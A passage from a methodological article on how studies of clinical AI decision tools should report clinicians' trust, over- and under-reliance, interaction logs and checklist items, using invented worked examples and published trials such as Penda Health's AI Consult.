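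The score also depends on when clinicians answer. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 clinicians rated their trust in an AI recommendation after each of 21 written cases. They were randomly assigned to one of two series of cases, and in both, the first four recommendations were right and the next two wrong. In the first series, average trust on a scale from 1 to 7 was 5.38 at the fourth case, 3.56 at the fifth and 3.21 at the last. In the second, it was 3.54 at the fifth case but had recovered to 4.32 by the last. If trust had been measured only at the end, the second group would have appeared to trust the AI more, although each series contained 10 right and 11 wrong recommendations. The cases, the order of the later errors and the time limit all differed between the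 series, so the study can't show which of these caused the gap.

The score may also measure something different for a written case than for a real patient. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, trace much current thinking to a 1995 model of trust in organisations, which defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. Under that model, a person who risks nothing can have confidence but not trust. A physician judging a written case risks little by following bad advice, so the rating may be a poor guide to how much the same physician would trust the AI when treating a real patient.

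Even a well-measured trust score can't show whether the trust is deserved. Wong and colleagues compare how trustworthy a system is with how trustworthy its users think it is. Trust is calibrated when the two match. Users over-trust a system when they think it is more trustworthy than it is, and under-trust it when they think it is less so. Investigators can check this roughly by asking physicians how many of 100 recommendations they expect to be right. If the invented tool is right 80 times out of 100, a physician who answers 95 trusts it too much, and one who answers 60 trusts it too little.

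A physician who correctly estimates that 80 of 100 AI recommendations are right still has to work out which 20 are wrong. A more useful test of calibration compares physicians' ratings or decisions in cases where the advice was right with those in cases where it was wrong. Investigators can do this only if they know the right answer for each case, which may be why so few of the 57 studies tried.

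### Why the agreement rate is not enough

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI output. It was also the most common measure in Jackson and colleagues' review, where eight of the 18 studies of clinicians' actions used it. Seven measured whether clinicians changed their decisions after seeing the advice, and only two measured agreement with wrong advice.

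An invented example shows what the agreement rate can hide. Two groups of 20 emergency physicians test an updated version of the scan tool on a difficult set of past visits. Each physician judges 25 visits, which makes 500 cases per group. The physician first decides alone whether the patient needs a scan, then sees the advice and makes a final decision. To keep the arithmetic simple, the first decisions turn out the same in both groups:

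- In 300 cases, the physician and the tool are both right.
- In 50 cases, both are wrong.
- In 150 cases, they disagree. The tool is right in 100 of these and the physician in 50.

The physicians alone are right in 350 cases (70%) and the tool alone in 400 (80%). No physician changes a decision that matches the tool's, so the result can change only in the 150 cases where the two differ.

| | Group A | Group B |
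|---|---|---|
| Switched to the tool's advice when it was right (of 100) | 70 | 60 |
| Switched to the tool's advice when it was wrong (of 50) | 20 | 30 |
| Final decisions that match the tool (of 500) | 440 (88%) | 440 (88%) |
| Final decisions that are right (of 500) | 400 (80%) | 380 (76%) |

Both groups switched 90 times, so they have the same agreement rate, but group A chose better when to switch. Let $g$ be the number of good switches, from a wrong decision to right advice, and $h$ the number of harmful ones, from a right decision to wrong advice. With $N$ cases,

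$$\text{agreement with the tool} = \text{agreement before advice} + \frac{g + h}{N}$$

$$\text{accuracy with the tool} = \text{accuracy alone} + \frac{g - h}{N}$$

Agreement and accuracy both happen to start at 70% here. In group A, agreement rises by 90/500, or 18 points, and accuracy by 50/500, or 10 points. In group B, agreement also rises by 18 points, but accuracy rises by only 30/500, or 6 points. Each switch raises the agreement rate by the same amount, whether it is harmful or good.

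A higher agreement rate is therefore not necessarily an improvement. If group A had always followed the tool, its agreement rate would have been 100%, but its accuracy would still have been 80%. If the physicians had switched only when the tool was right, they would have been right in 450 cases (90%), and their agreement rate would also have been 90%, close to the actual 88%.

Authors can show the difference by reporting two error rates among the disagreements. Over-reliance, the share of cases in which physicians abandoned a correct decision to follow incorrect advice, is 20/50 (40%) in group A and 30/50 (60%) in group B. Under-reliance, the share in which they kept an incorrect decision despite correct advice, is 30% in group A and 40% in group B. DECIDE-AI's item 12 covers agreement and changes of mind, but authors can satisfy it without separating correct advice from incorrect advice.

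These rates are imprecise because only 50 of the 500 cases in each group can show over-reliance. Even if every case were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference between the groups would run from about 1 to 39 points.

When clinicians choose a number, such as a dose, some researchers calculate the weight on advice, which is the change in the decision divided by the change the advice called for. If a physician plans to give 10 mg, the tool recommends 20 mg and the physician gives 14 mg, the weight is 4/10, or 0.4. Clinicians may also accept part of a recommendation, as the Kenyan officers often did, and researchers can't record this if they offer only "accept" and "reject".

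### When there is no first decision

Calculating over-reliance requires knowing what the physician would have done without the tool, which investigators usually learn from a first decision in the interaction log. Group A's final decisions matched the tool's wrong advice in 70 of 100 cases, but in 50 of those cases the physicians had already made the same mistake on their own. Without the first decisions, investigators could mistake all 70 cases for over-reliance.

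Cusacovich and colleagues dealt with this problem in simulated consultations without asking physicians for a first decision. Their AI assistant also produced suggestions in consultations where physicians couldn't see them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first-choice diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where it was visible and 38.8% where it was hidden (both adjusted for differences between physicians and cases). So most of the matches with visible wrong advice would probably have happened even if physicians hadn't seen it. The odds ratio was 2.08, but its confidence interval ran from 0.89 to 5.19, so the study suggests over-reliance without establishing it.

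Hiding the AI's advice doesn't change how physicians work, but asking them for a first decision can, because people may be slower to change a decision they have already made. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to the AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. If the invented hospital plans to show advice from the start, a study that makes physicians decide first may underestimate how much they will rely on it.

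Whether more deference to an AI helps or harms can depend on how accurate the AI is. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and they scored slightly higher when they saw its opinion before forming their own. With a less accurate system the same order could do harm, so a report should give both the order and the AI's standalone accuracy.

### Experiments with wrong advice

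Accurate tools produce few errors to study, so experimenters often insert errors deliberately. The experiment by Choudhury and colleagues included 59 nurses and nine physicians. They saw a short case with a diagnosis and recommendation, accepted or rejected the recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learnt whether it had been right. They earned ten points for each good decision and lost ten for each bad one.

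Participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and 568 of the 680 right ones (83.5%). After adjustment, their trust in wrong recommendations was 0.77 points lower than in right ones. They had some sense of which advice was bad and acted on it to some degree, but they accepted half of the wrong recommendations despite trusting them less. Choudhury and colleagues note that they compared averages and did not test whether an individual's trust in a recommendation led that person to accept it.

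The 50% is hard to interpret as over-reliance because participants never decided without the AI. Some might have made the same mistake alone. Others may have had little basis for judging a diagnosis, because most participants were nurses from a paid online panel and nobody checked their self-reported credentials. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mostly on their own judgement.

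The handling of missing answers also affected the results. One series had a limit of 45 seconds per case, and participants ran out of time without deciding on 50 occasions. Choudhury and colleagues counted these as rejections, reasoning that anyone who trusted the advice enough to act on it would have accepted it in time. Leaving them out lowers the share of right recommendations that participants rejected from 16.5% to 13.1%, and raises the share of wrong ones they accepted from 50% to 51.7%. The paper reports both versions, which show that this choice affects the measure of under-reliance more than that of over-reliance.

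Randomising the quality of the advice gives firmer evidence that errors cause harm. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which half of the physicians received ChatGPT advice with errors in three of six cases and the other half received unaltered advice. All of them had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and could choose whether to consult the advice. The group with errors gave the right first-choice diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other group. The adjusted difference was 18.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

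The average over six cases understates the effect of a single error. The reasoning score, the trial's main outcome, dropped by 14 points. If the errors had no effect on the three cases with unaltered advice, the drop on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT at all, and the errors can hardly have misled the rest. But a physician who spotted one error may have become more suspicious of the good advice, in which case part of the drop came from under-reliance. Scores alone can't separate that part from the effect of following wrong advice.

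*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* later tested a remedy. In this trial, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which helped. The traffic light is also AI advice, so physicians could rely on it when it is wrong. A report on such a tool should include how often the colour was wrong and what physicians did in those cases.

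In both ChatGPT trials half the cases contained errors, and in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment slightly more than half of the recommendations were wrong. Few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong that often. Physicians might check less when errors are rare, so the rate of over-reliance could be higher in practice than in these experiments, even though the total number of harmful switches would be lower. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues approached this in their mammography study by making the first ten suggestions correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

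A report on an experiment like these should give the number of errors and where they came in the sequence, because a run of good advice at the start can build trust. It should also state whether participants received any warning or feedback and how the investigators chose the errors, since an absurd recommendation is easier to reject than a plausible one.

### Should a guideline require trust?

The main argument for a trust item is that reliance figures cover only clinicians who look at the advice. A physician who distrusts the scan tool may never open it, and investigators could use a questionnaire to find out why. Attitudes measured beforehand may also predict behaviour. In two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians with negative attitudes to AI agreed with it less often, although another study found no effect on decisions. In live care, investigators may not know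 for weeks, if ever, whether a scan was necessary, but they can collect questionnaire responses the same day.

The main argument against reporting trust scores is that readers tend to treat a high score as a success. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 28 reported increases in trust, confidence or willingness to use the system. Strong and colleagues warn against taking such increases as evidence that clinicians rely on AI appropriately. Explanations of the AI's reasoning raised trust or similar attitudes in four of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, but in three they did more harm to performance when the AI was wrong. Jackson and colleagues want researchers to aim for "appropriate trust", where clinicians accept advice only when it deserves acceptance. A questionnaire can't establish that without data on what clinicians did and whether the advice was right.

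Strong and colleagues recommend measuring trust ratings alongside behaviour and how well reliance matches the correct answer. That is sensible for a study mainly about trust, but a lot to ask of every evaluation. If a guideline can add only one item, reliance is the better choice, because following wrong advice or ignoring right advice can directly affect a patient. Authors would report how often clinicians switched to right advice and to wrong advice, or state that they had no reference standard or no record of clinicians' decisions before seeing the advice.

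The lack of an agreed scale also seems a fairly weak reason to leave out trust, because a reporting guideline doesn't have to prescribe a measure. DECIDE-AI's item on usability doesn't, and authors who didn't study a topic can comply by saying so and explaining why. Under a similar item on trust, authors could state whether they measured it and, if so, with which questions, about which task and when. This would take a sentence or two and let reviewers see which scales researchers use, which might help the field settle on one.

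For group A of the invented study, a paragraph covering both trust and reliance might read: "Physicians were right in 350 of 500 cases before seeing the advice and in 400 after seeing it. The tool disagreed with their first decision in 150 cases. They switched to its advice in 70 of the 100 cases where it was right and in 20 of the 50 where it was wrong. All 20 physicians completed the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale, worded to refer to the scan tool, before the first case and after the last. Their mean score rose from 4.1 to 4.9 out of 7."

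## Reporting interaction logs

Investigators usually count good and harmful switches from the interaction log, the time-stamped record of what the system showed and what the user did with it. The table gives the log of one visit in the invented trial.

| Time | Event | What investigators can calculate from it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Physician records a first decision, "scan" | Share of visits with a first decision |
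| 14:02:12 | Screen displays a notice that advice is ready | Share of visits with advice shown |
| 14:02:31 | Physician opens the advice, "don't scan" | Share of visits with advice opened |
| 14:03:05 | Physician closes the advice | Time on screen (34 seconds) |
| 14:04:20 | Physician records a final decision, "don't scan" | Agreement rate and changes of decision |

If the physician had stuck with "scan", the software would have prompted for a reason and saved the answer. A chatbot's log also contains every question and reply, in order.

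Investigators need rules to turn these events into outcomes, because a consultant might cancel a scan an hour after the physician ordered it, or two physicians might open the advice for the same patient. A report should define each event, including what triggers it, and state which decision counts as final and whose it is. It should also give the software version, because an update can change what triggers an event.

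### What the guidelines cover

DECIDE-AI's items 10a and 12 cover results drawn from a log, namely use, adherence and agreement. A report of the invented trial could satisfy much of them by stating that physicians used the tool in 600 visits and changed their decision in 90, and by giving reasons for any departures from the advice. No item covers what counted as "use" or how many events the software failed to save. Item 17, on whether and how data and code are available, comes closest to covering log access, but "not available" would satisfy it.

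CHART covers conversations in more detail. Besides the study prompts and all the replies, authors report how they reached the model, when and where they queried it, and whether they entered prompts in separate sessions. Session boundaries are worth marking in a physician's log too, because an earlier question can affect a later answer. As in TRIPOD-LLM, though, the items on prompts don't cover questions that physicians type themselves.

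*Guidance for reporting analyses of metadata on electronic health record use* (2024) describes four common types of data on record use, explains how to combine them into measures, and advises on reporting the analysis. It isn't specific to AI, but many of the same questions apply to logs of AI advice.

### Four change rates from one log

In the earlier examples, physicians in the invented trial opened the advice for 850 of their 1,000 patients. Suppose instead that they used the tool less and the log recorded the counts in this flow diagram.

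```
1,000 eligible visits
  |
  |--> 180 advice not shown
  |       90 no tenderness grade
  |       60 physician decided before it was ready
  |       30 software fault
  v
820 advice shown
  |
  |--> 220 advice not opened
  v
600 advice opened
  |
  |--> 100 no first decision in the log
  |       70 physician opened the advice first
  |       30 software did not save the decision
  v
500 first decision recorded
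  |
  |--> 350 already matched the advice
  |--> 60 differed, and the physician kept it
  v
90 differed, and the physician changed it
```

The 90 changes are 18% of the visits with a first decision, 15% of those where physicians opened the advice, 11% of those with advice shown and 9% of all eligible visits. They are also 60% of the 150 visits in which the physician and the tool disagreed. All five percentages are correct, so readers could not interpret one reported without its denominator.

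The best denominator depends on the question. A hospital deciding whether to install the tool would want to know how often it changes a decision among all eligible patients, while a developer trying to make the advice more convincing would look at the 150 disagreements.

The lower rates of 15%, 11% and 9% are less certain because they count the 100 visits without a first decision as visits where the advice changed nothing. If the advice had changed the decision in all of them, the total would be 190 changed decisions, or 19% of eligible visits. The report could therefore give a range of 9% to 19%, which is more honest than a single figure.

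Investigators also shouldn't compare the whole control arm with only the visits where physicians opened the advice. Suppose physicians in the invented trial ordered scans for 34% of patients with the tool and 40% without it. If they opened the advice mainly for doubtful cases and ordered scans for 45% of those, comparing 45% with 40% would make the tool seem to increase scanning. Randomisation made the two arms similar, but it didn't make the visits with opened advice similar to the control arm, because physicians chose when to open it.

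### Time and the inactivity cut-off

Most hospitals' record systems keep an audit log of who viewed or changed each patient's record. Hospitals keep these logs for security and privacy, but researchers also use them to estimate how long clinicians spend on the computer. The log records only the times of individual actions, such as clicks and keystrokes, so researchers have to decide which gaps between them count as work.

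Suppose a physician in the invented trial clicks at 0, 4, 8, 38, 42, 112, 116, 356 and 360 seconds. The physician spends the 30-second gap reading the notes, the 70-second gap reading and weighing the advice, and the four-minute gap with another patient. If the analyst counts only gaps shorter than a cut-off, the measured time ranges from 20 to 360 seconds, depending on the cut-off.

| Cut-off for inactivity | Time counted |
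|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 90 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 6 minutes |

The physician actually spent two minutes on the patient. The 90-second cut-off gives the right answer only because of how long the gaps happened to be.

All four cut-offs appear in the studies that Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022) reviewed in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*. The software company Epic uses five seconds in its measures, and its competitor Cerner uses 45 seconds along with minimum counts of keystrokes, clicks and mouse movement. The review covered 102 articles published between July 2019 and December 2021. Only 34 of the 58 that measured active time in the record explained how they had defined it or cited a paper that did. Eight of the 102 reported checking any measures against another source.

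A short cut-off can leave out time that clinicians spend using a tool. If they read the invented tool's advice for 40 seconds without clicking, a 45-second cut-off adds 6.7 hours over 600 openings, while a five-second cut-off adds nothing. Seventeen articles in the review warned that current measures may undercount record use, for example when clinicians read without clicking. Investigators could report the result with two or three cut-offs so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the cut-off.

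Studies also divide the time by different units, including days, appointments, patients and clinic hours. The 22 studies that defined "after hours" by the clock used seven different periods. Rule and colleagues recommend publishing conversion factors, such as the average number of appointments per day, so that readers can compare results. They also found that measures supplied by software companies had covered only physicians and advanced practice providers. If the invented hospital moved the tenderness grading to nurses, such a measure would show physicians saving time and miss the nurses' extra work.

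In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, observers watched emergency physicians during a shift, and the researchers used logs to estimate the work done afterwards. They collected events until the physician's next shift began or 48 hours had passed, whichever came first. They left one physician out of the after-shift analysis because administrative duties probably accounted for the events. A similar study of the scan tool would need rules like these in its protocol.

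### AI Consult at Penda Health

An earlier study used AI Consult's logs from the Kenyan clinics that later hosted the tool's randomised trial. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's introduction at 15 Penda clinics in Nairobi between January and April 2025. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each clinic to have the tool. After some clinicians left, 57 had the tool and 49 didn't.

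Each time a clinician finished a field in the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sent the notes so far to the model. The model returned green for no concerns, yellow for moderate concerns or red for a safety-critical problem. Clinicians could ignore a yellow alert but had to acknowledge a red one before continuing. If they then changed the entry, the model checked it again. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran the same checks and logged the results but did not show them.

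Korom and colleagues defined two outcomes using these colours. A visit "started red" if the first check in any category, such as diagnosis or treatment, was red, and was "left in red" if the last check in any category was red. Suppose a clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic, gets a red alert, removes the drug and gets a green result. That visit started red but was not left in red. If the clinician had acknowledged the alert and kept the antibiotic, the visit would count under both outcomes.

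At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups were left in red, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and sent each clinician their own rate and rank among colleagues. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The share that started red fell from 45% to 35% with the tool and stayed between 45% and 50% without it. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. This conclusion is more plausible because the tool also ran hidden checks in the group that couldn't see alerts. Without those checks, a general improvement at the clinics could have looked like an effect of the tool.

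Both measures depend on how the model rates the written notes. A clinician can turn a red alert green by writing more, without changing the treatment. By the end, notes were longer with the tool, at about 600 characters compared with 490, and the rankings gave clinicians a reason to turn alerts green. To test the "left in red" rate, doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of visits. They found treatment errors in 68% of visits left in red for treatment, 54% of those left in yellow and 34% of those left in green. For diagnostic tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. The "left in red" rate is therefore a reasonable indicator of treatment quality but not of how well clinicians chose tests.

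The study's main result was that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as rated by doctors. Since the doctors judged only the notes, part of this reduction may reflect better documentation rather than better care. In follow-up calls, there was no significant difference in how many patients were still unwell.

Readers need the denominators to interpret other numbers in the paper. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the replies they rated, but they rated only one in eight, so 12% of all 155,450 replies received a thumbs-up. The abstract gives 39,849 visits, whereas the two groups in the text add up to 39,579. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion, but readers can notice it only because the paper reports how many visits were excluded at each step.

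The log also had gaps early in the rollout, when an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the tool had issued several red alerts. The software did not yet track acknowledgements, and red alerts did not appear reliably, so nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them. A log of the model's output does not show what the clinician saw, and a report should give the date from which the log is complete for each kind of event.

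The time results are harder to interpret. Median attending time was 16.4 minutes per visit for clinicians with the tool and 13.0 for those without it. Korom and colleagues found that the gap grew with the number of checks in a visit and suggest that clinicians spent the extra time responding to feedback. But each response can trigger another check, so visits with the same number of checks may not be comparable between groups. In the later randomised trial, Agweyu and colleagues found that the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both arms.

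Adoption figures for the tool's first version, which clinicians had to open themselves, vary just as much, so a single figure means little without its dates. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports its use in 56,050 of 258,106 visits (21.7%) between February and October 2024, with the rate rising from 4% to 47% over that period. Korom and colleagues put adoption of the same version at about 60% of visits.

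The randomised trial, which found no significant reduction in treatment failure, began four days after this study ended. Its investigators offered the clinical officers no extra incentives to use the tool. Its flow diagram shows 17,626 patients screened, 9,347 analysed and 13 visits that the investigators could not link to a record. But the investigators counted every patient of an officer with the tool as exposed to it, and the diagram doesn't show how many visits produced an alert. That number would help readers judge whether officers had enough chances to act on the tool's advice.

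### What an event does not prove

A click on the advice does not prove that the physician read it. Physicians may close a box unread to reach the next screen, or read the advice on a colleague's screen without leaving a logged event. Investigators can estimate how often logged openings were read by watching a sample of visits. If an observer in the invented trial saw physicians read the advice in 30 of 40 logged openings, they probably read it in about 450 of the 600 openings, and perhaps fewer, since people may read the advice more often when someone is watching.

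The log alone can't show whether an override was correct. In the Penda study, the doctors found no treatment error in about a third of the visits left in red for treatment, so some clinicians may have been right to keep their plan. Accepting the tool's advice can also be a mistake. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 records from the tool's first version and found harmful recommendations in 115. Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes.

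The same review found that clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, although the model's advice on managing the patient nearly always matched local guidelines. An unchanged note can mean that the clinician ignored the advice, had already done what it recommended, or acted on it without writing anything down. Investigators who define "accepted" as a change in the notes would count all three as rejections.

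Reasons entered in a log can be a formality. If the software won't continue without a reason, a busy physician may pick the first option on the list. Suppose that in 38 of the 60 invented visits where physicians kept a decision that differed from the advice, they chose "clinical judgement", the first option. That might be the true reason or just the quickest answer. Authors should report whether a reason was compulsory, the options in order, and how often physicians chose each one. Short interviews soon after the shift would help more than a longer list of options.

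### Privacy and shared formats

Logs contain information about both patients and staff, and patients' names can appear in anything clinicians type. Penda trained its clinicians to leave identifying details out of their notes, but its data team still found possible identifiers in about five of every 10,000 notes and removed them. Physicians typing questions to a chatbot may be less careful, so investigators who publish transcripts should report who checked them for identifiers and what they found.

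CHART has an item on protecting patients' health information but none on protecting clinicians. In the invented trial, with 40 physicians per arm in four departments, a log line such as "trainee, night shift, 3 March" could identify one person. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* notes that lawyers can use audit trails in malpractice cases, for instance to show whether a clinician saw an important note at once or hours later. Lawyers could make similar use of a log that shows a physician rejecting correct advice.

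A report should state who could see each clinician's results during the study, because clinicians may behave differently when their manager is watching. This also shows how the investigators protected staff. At Penda, the researchers received data without clinicians' identities, but the clinics' managers tracked each clinician's rate and coached those who lagged.

Anonymity protects staff but limits the analysis. Of the 57 clinicians with the tool, 36 answered Penda's anonymous survey, and all 36 said the tool had improved their care. But nobody can match their answers to the log to find out whether the other 21 were the ones who ignored the alerts. Investigators could instead link surveys to logs through a code held by someone outside the hospital, with the clinicians' consent.

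Hospitals can seldom publish raw logs, but they can share the log format. Rule and colleagues call for standard measures of record use, and Wong and colleagues propose a minimal set of items for reporting an AI system's calibration together with users' trust and reliance on the same task. A common format for logs of AI advice would support both. It could start with a visit code, a user code, the software version, the advice, and the times when the software displayed the advice, the user opened it and the user recorded each decision. Two hospitals that used the same fields could calculate the change rate in the same way without exchanging patient data.

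Even without an agreed format, authors can publish their event definitions, their analysis code and a made-up sample log that others can run the code on. Agweyu and colleagues have made the full instructions to the model public and plan to deposit de-identified pairs of officers' entries and the tool's replies within a year of publication. To see what officers had on their screens, other researchers can request a working demonstration of the system for a set-up fee of $700 and up to $500 a month.

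## Combining guidelines in one report: what evaluators have added

No single guideline covers everything readers need to know about the invented scan trial. CONSORT 2025 covers the trial and CONSORT-AI covers the tool, but much of what the physicians did falls under DECIDE-AI, which is meant for an earlier stage of testing. Of the 32 frameworks that Evans and colleagues reviewed, DECIDE-AI was the only one with detailed recommendations on evaluating usability, so trial investigators have good reason to borrow from it. They can fill other gaps by using older CONSORT extensions, conducting interviews, and registering workload and trust outcomes before the trial starts.

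### CONSORT-AI with a second checklist

Nobody seems to have published a trial that followed both CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI. The nearest example is the randomised trial of AI Consult in Kenya, in which Agweyu and colleagues combined CONSORT-AI with the CONSORT extension for cluster trials.

CONSORT-AI covers details such as the model (the May 2025 release of GPT-4o), its settings, the meaning of each alert colour and the officers' freedom to ignore the advice. The cluster extension covers the effect of randomising officers instead of patients. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per officer, which implies an intracluster correlation (ρ) of about 0.006. The extension also calls for the observed ρ for the primary outcome, but the main text does not give it.

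The study's table of patients shows that some clinics' patients were split unevenly between the arms. At the Kawangware clinic, 24 patients saw an officer in the control arm and 329 saw an officer with the tool. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 585 and 90, respectively. If some clinics see sicker patients, this imbalance may be why treatment failed slightly more often with the tool, although the analysis that adjusted for clinic and officer leaned toward fewer failures.

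Even with two checklists, it is hard to tell which patients the main analysis includes. According to the Methods section, encounters in which a patient saw an officer from the wrong arm stayed in the main analysis and were excluded only from a second, "per-protocol" one. But according to the Results section, the investigators left 254 encounters with possible misclassification out of the main analysis. The patient counts fit the Results section, because the two analyses differ by only 33 encounters. Both analyses gave an odds ratio of 0.77, but neither seems to include the 254 encounters, so comparing them can't show whether leaving those encounters out affected the result. This information belongs under item 21b of CONSORT 2025, which covers who is included in each analysis.

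Neither checklist has an item on officers' workload or trust, and the trial reported no questionnaire on either. The investigators had not planned the comparison of consultation times in advance. DECIDE-AI's item 14a would at least have called for a statement about usability.

The investigators in the scan trial could complete CONSORT 2025 and CONSORT-AI in full, then add the seven DECIDE-AI subitems that have little or no equivalent in either: 3b (user recruitment), 7 (human factors methods), 9b (user characteristics), 10b (changes to workflow), 12 (agreement), 14a (usability) and 14b (learning curves). That makes 51 entries, compared with 71 if they completed all three checklists. They should list the subitems they used and not claim to have followed DECIDE-AI as a whole.

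### Borrowing from other CONSORT extensions

Hopewell and colleagues list CONSORT extensions for outcomes, patient-reported outcomes, cluster trials and non-drug treatments. Three of these help with problems that CONSORT-AI leaves open.

A result such as "workload fell by 10%" is incomplete without the questionnaire and the date. CONSORT 2025 already covers the variable and the time point. CONSORT-Outcomes, the extension for outcomes, goes further, with themes that include who supplied the information, how the investigators measured the outcome and why they chose it, according to *Primary outcome reporting in clinical trials for older adults with depression*. Item P6a of CONSORT-PRO, the extension for patient-reported outcomes, covers the questionnaire, the person who completed it and the method of collection.

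Authors often don't report how people completed a questionnaire. *Low-quality of patient-reported outcome reporting in randomized clinical trials* examined 116 trials of treatments for major depression. Of these, 88% named the questionnaire and 76% said who completed it, but only 13% specified whether people answered on paper, by phone or online. These details also matter when physicians answer questionnaires. A physician who rates a new tool on a hospital computer may wonder whether the head of department can see the answers.

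Another problem is unanswered questionnaires, which CONSORT-PRO covers in item P12a, on statistical approaches to missing data. In the scan trial, ten physicians with the tool didn't return the NASA-TLX. The trial's report could give a tipping point, the average score among those ten at which the difference between the arms would disappear, which is 65. Readers could then judge whether physicians who didn't answer might plausibly have found the work that much harder than those who did.

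Under the extension for non-pharmacological treatments, authors describe the care providers in each arm, including their qualifications and experience, and whether and how they checked that providers kept to the protocol. The provider details fill the gap that CONSORT 2025 leaves on physicians' baseline characteristics.

*Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* combines this extension with TIDieR, a template for describing interventions in enough detail for others to repeat them. The trial tested a way of talking to surgical patients about AI, not an AI system, but the combination would also suit a trial of an AI tool. The intervention may also include people other than the physician. At Penda, for example, Korom and colleagues tested the managers' coaching along with the software, so a hospital that installed only the software would not be repeating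 their study.

### Interviews and observation beside a trial

A process evaluation studies how people delivered and received an intervention, usually alongside a trial. *Process evaluation for the STAMINA randomised controlled trial* is a protocol from a British trial unrelated to AI. It covers reach, dose and fidelity, as DECIDE-AI's item 10a does, and adds interviews with patients. The evaluators collect all the data before anyone knows the trial's outcome. Otherwise, an interviewer who knew that a tool had failed might look for reasons, and interviewees might supply them. Some of the evaluators also help to deliver the trial, which is worth reporting because patients may be less willing to criticise the trial when speaking to them.

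The fullest example for a clinical AI tool is *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, which was carried out at Penda before the randomised trial. Researchers from PATH, a health organisation, picked eight of Penda's 16 clinics to include both heavy and light users of AI Consult, then randomly selected 42 staff there. Seven took part in sessions that mapped each step of a visit, 25 gave interviews, and ten managers joined a focus group to check the findings. No new themes appeared after the 18th interview.

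The logs showed that clinicians used the tool in about a fifth of visits, and the interviews suggested this was partly because they often didn't open it when a case seemed familiar. The researchers concluded that a tool clinicians have to open themselves is liable to go unused because of overconfidence, and recommended considering alternatives. The logs alone couldn't have shown the reason, because a visit without AI looks the same in them whether the clinician was confident, rushed or unaware of the button.

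These interviews concern the tool's first version, not the automatic one used in the trial, which limits what they can explain. Agweyu and colleagues cite a mixed-methods evaluation at Penda, apparently this one, to explain why patients were equally satisfied in both arms. Interviews during the trial would have been better evidence, because some officers may have felt differently about advice they hadn't asked for.

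The choice of interviewees also limits what a study can show. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* draws on 30 interviews at a Californian health system where 163 clinicians had used an AI scribe. Only 99 were eligible, because the researchers invited "champions" with a strong interest in medical informatics and clinicians with more than 50 AI-assisted visits. This selection suits a study of why clinicians edit the drafts, but it can't show why others hardly used the scribe. The paper reports these numbers, so readers can see the limit.

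In the scan trial, the investigators could interview the five physicians who opened the advice most often and the five who opened it least, before anyone analysed the results.

### Registering workload and trust in advance

Investigators who collect questionnaires, timings and logs could feature only the favourable results in a paper. Registration makes this harder. The ISRCTN entry *Artificial intelligence to help improve fetal ultrasound scanning* describes a trial in which sonographers scanned pregnant women with and without AI. The primary outcome is the detection of abnormalities. The secondary outcomes are the time taken and the sonographer's cognitive load, measured with the NASA-TLX after each scan.

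The entry doesn't specify whether the score is weighted, and it gives the time point as "baseline" although the sonographers answer after scanning. It still commits the investigators to one questionnaire and one time point if they registered it before the first scan, which readers can check from the registration date.

Investigators who study professionals sometimes think they don't need to register their studies. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital, was registered retrospectively, in September 2025. The investigators had not considered registration mandatory at the start because the participants were physicians and the outcomes concerned their work. They finalised the protocol, outcomes and analysis plan before enrolling anyone, and published these with the paper. That is much better than nothing, but readers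 have to take the investigators' word for the dates.

### The reporting table for the invented trial

The table assembles the main entries about the clinicians and the tool. All the numbers are invented. "NPT" is the extension for non-pharmacological treatments.

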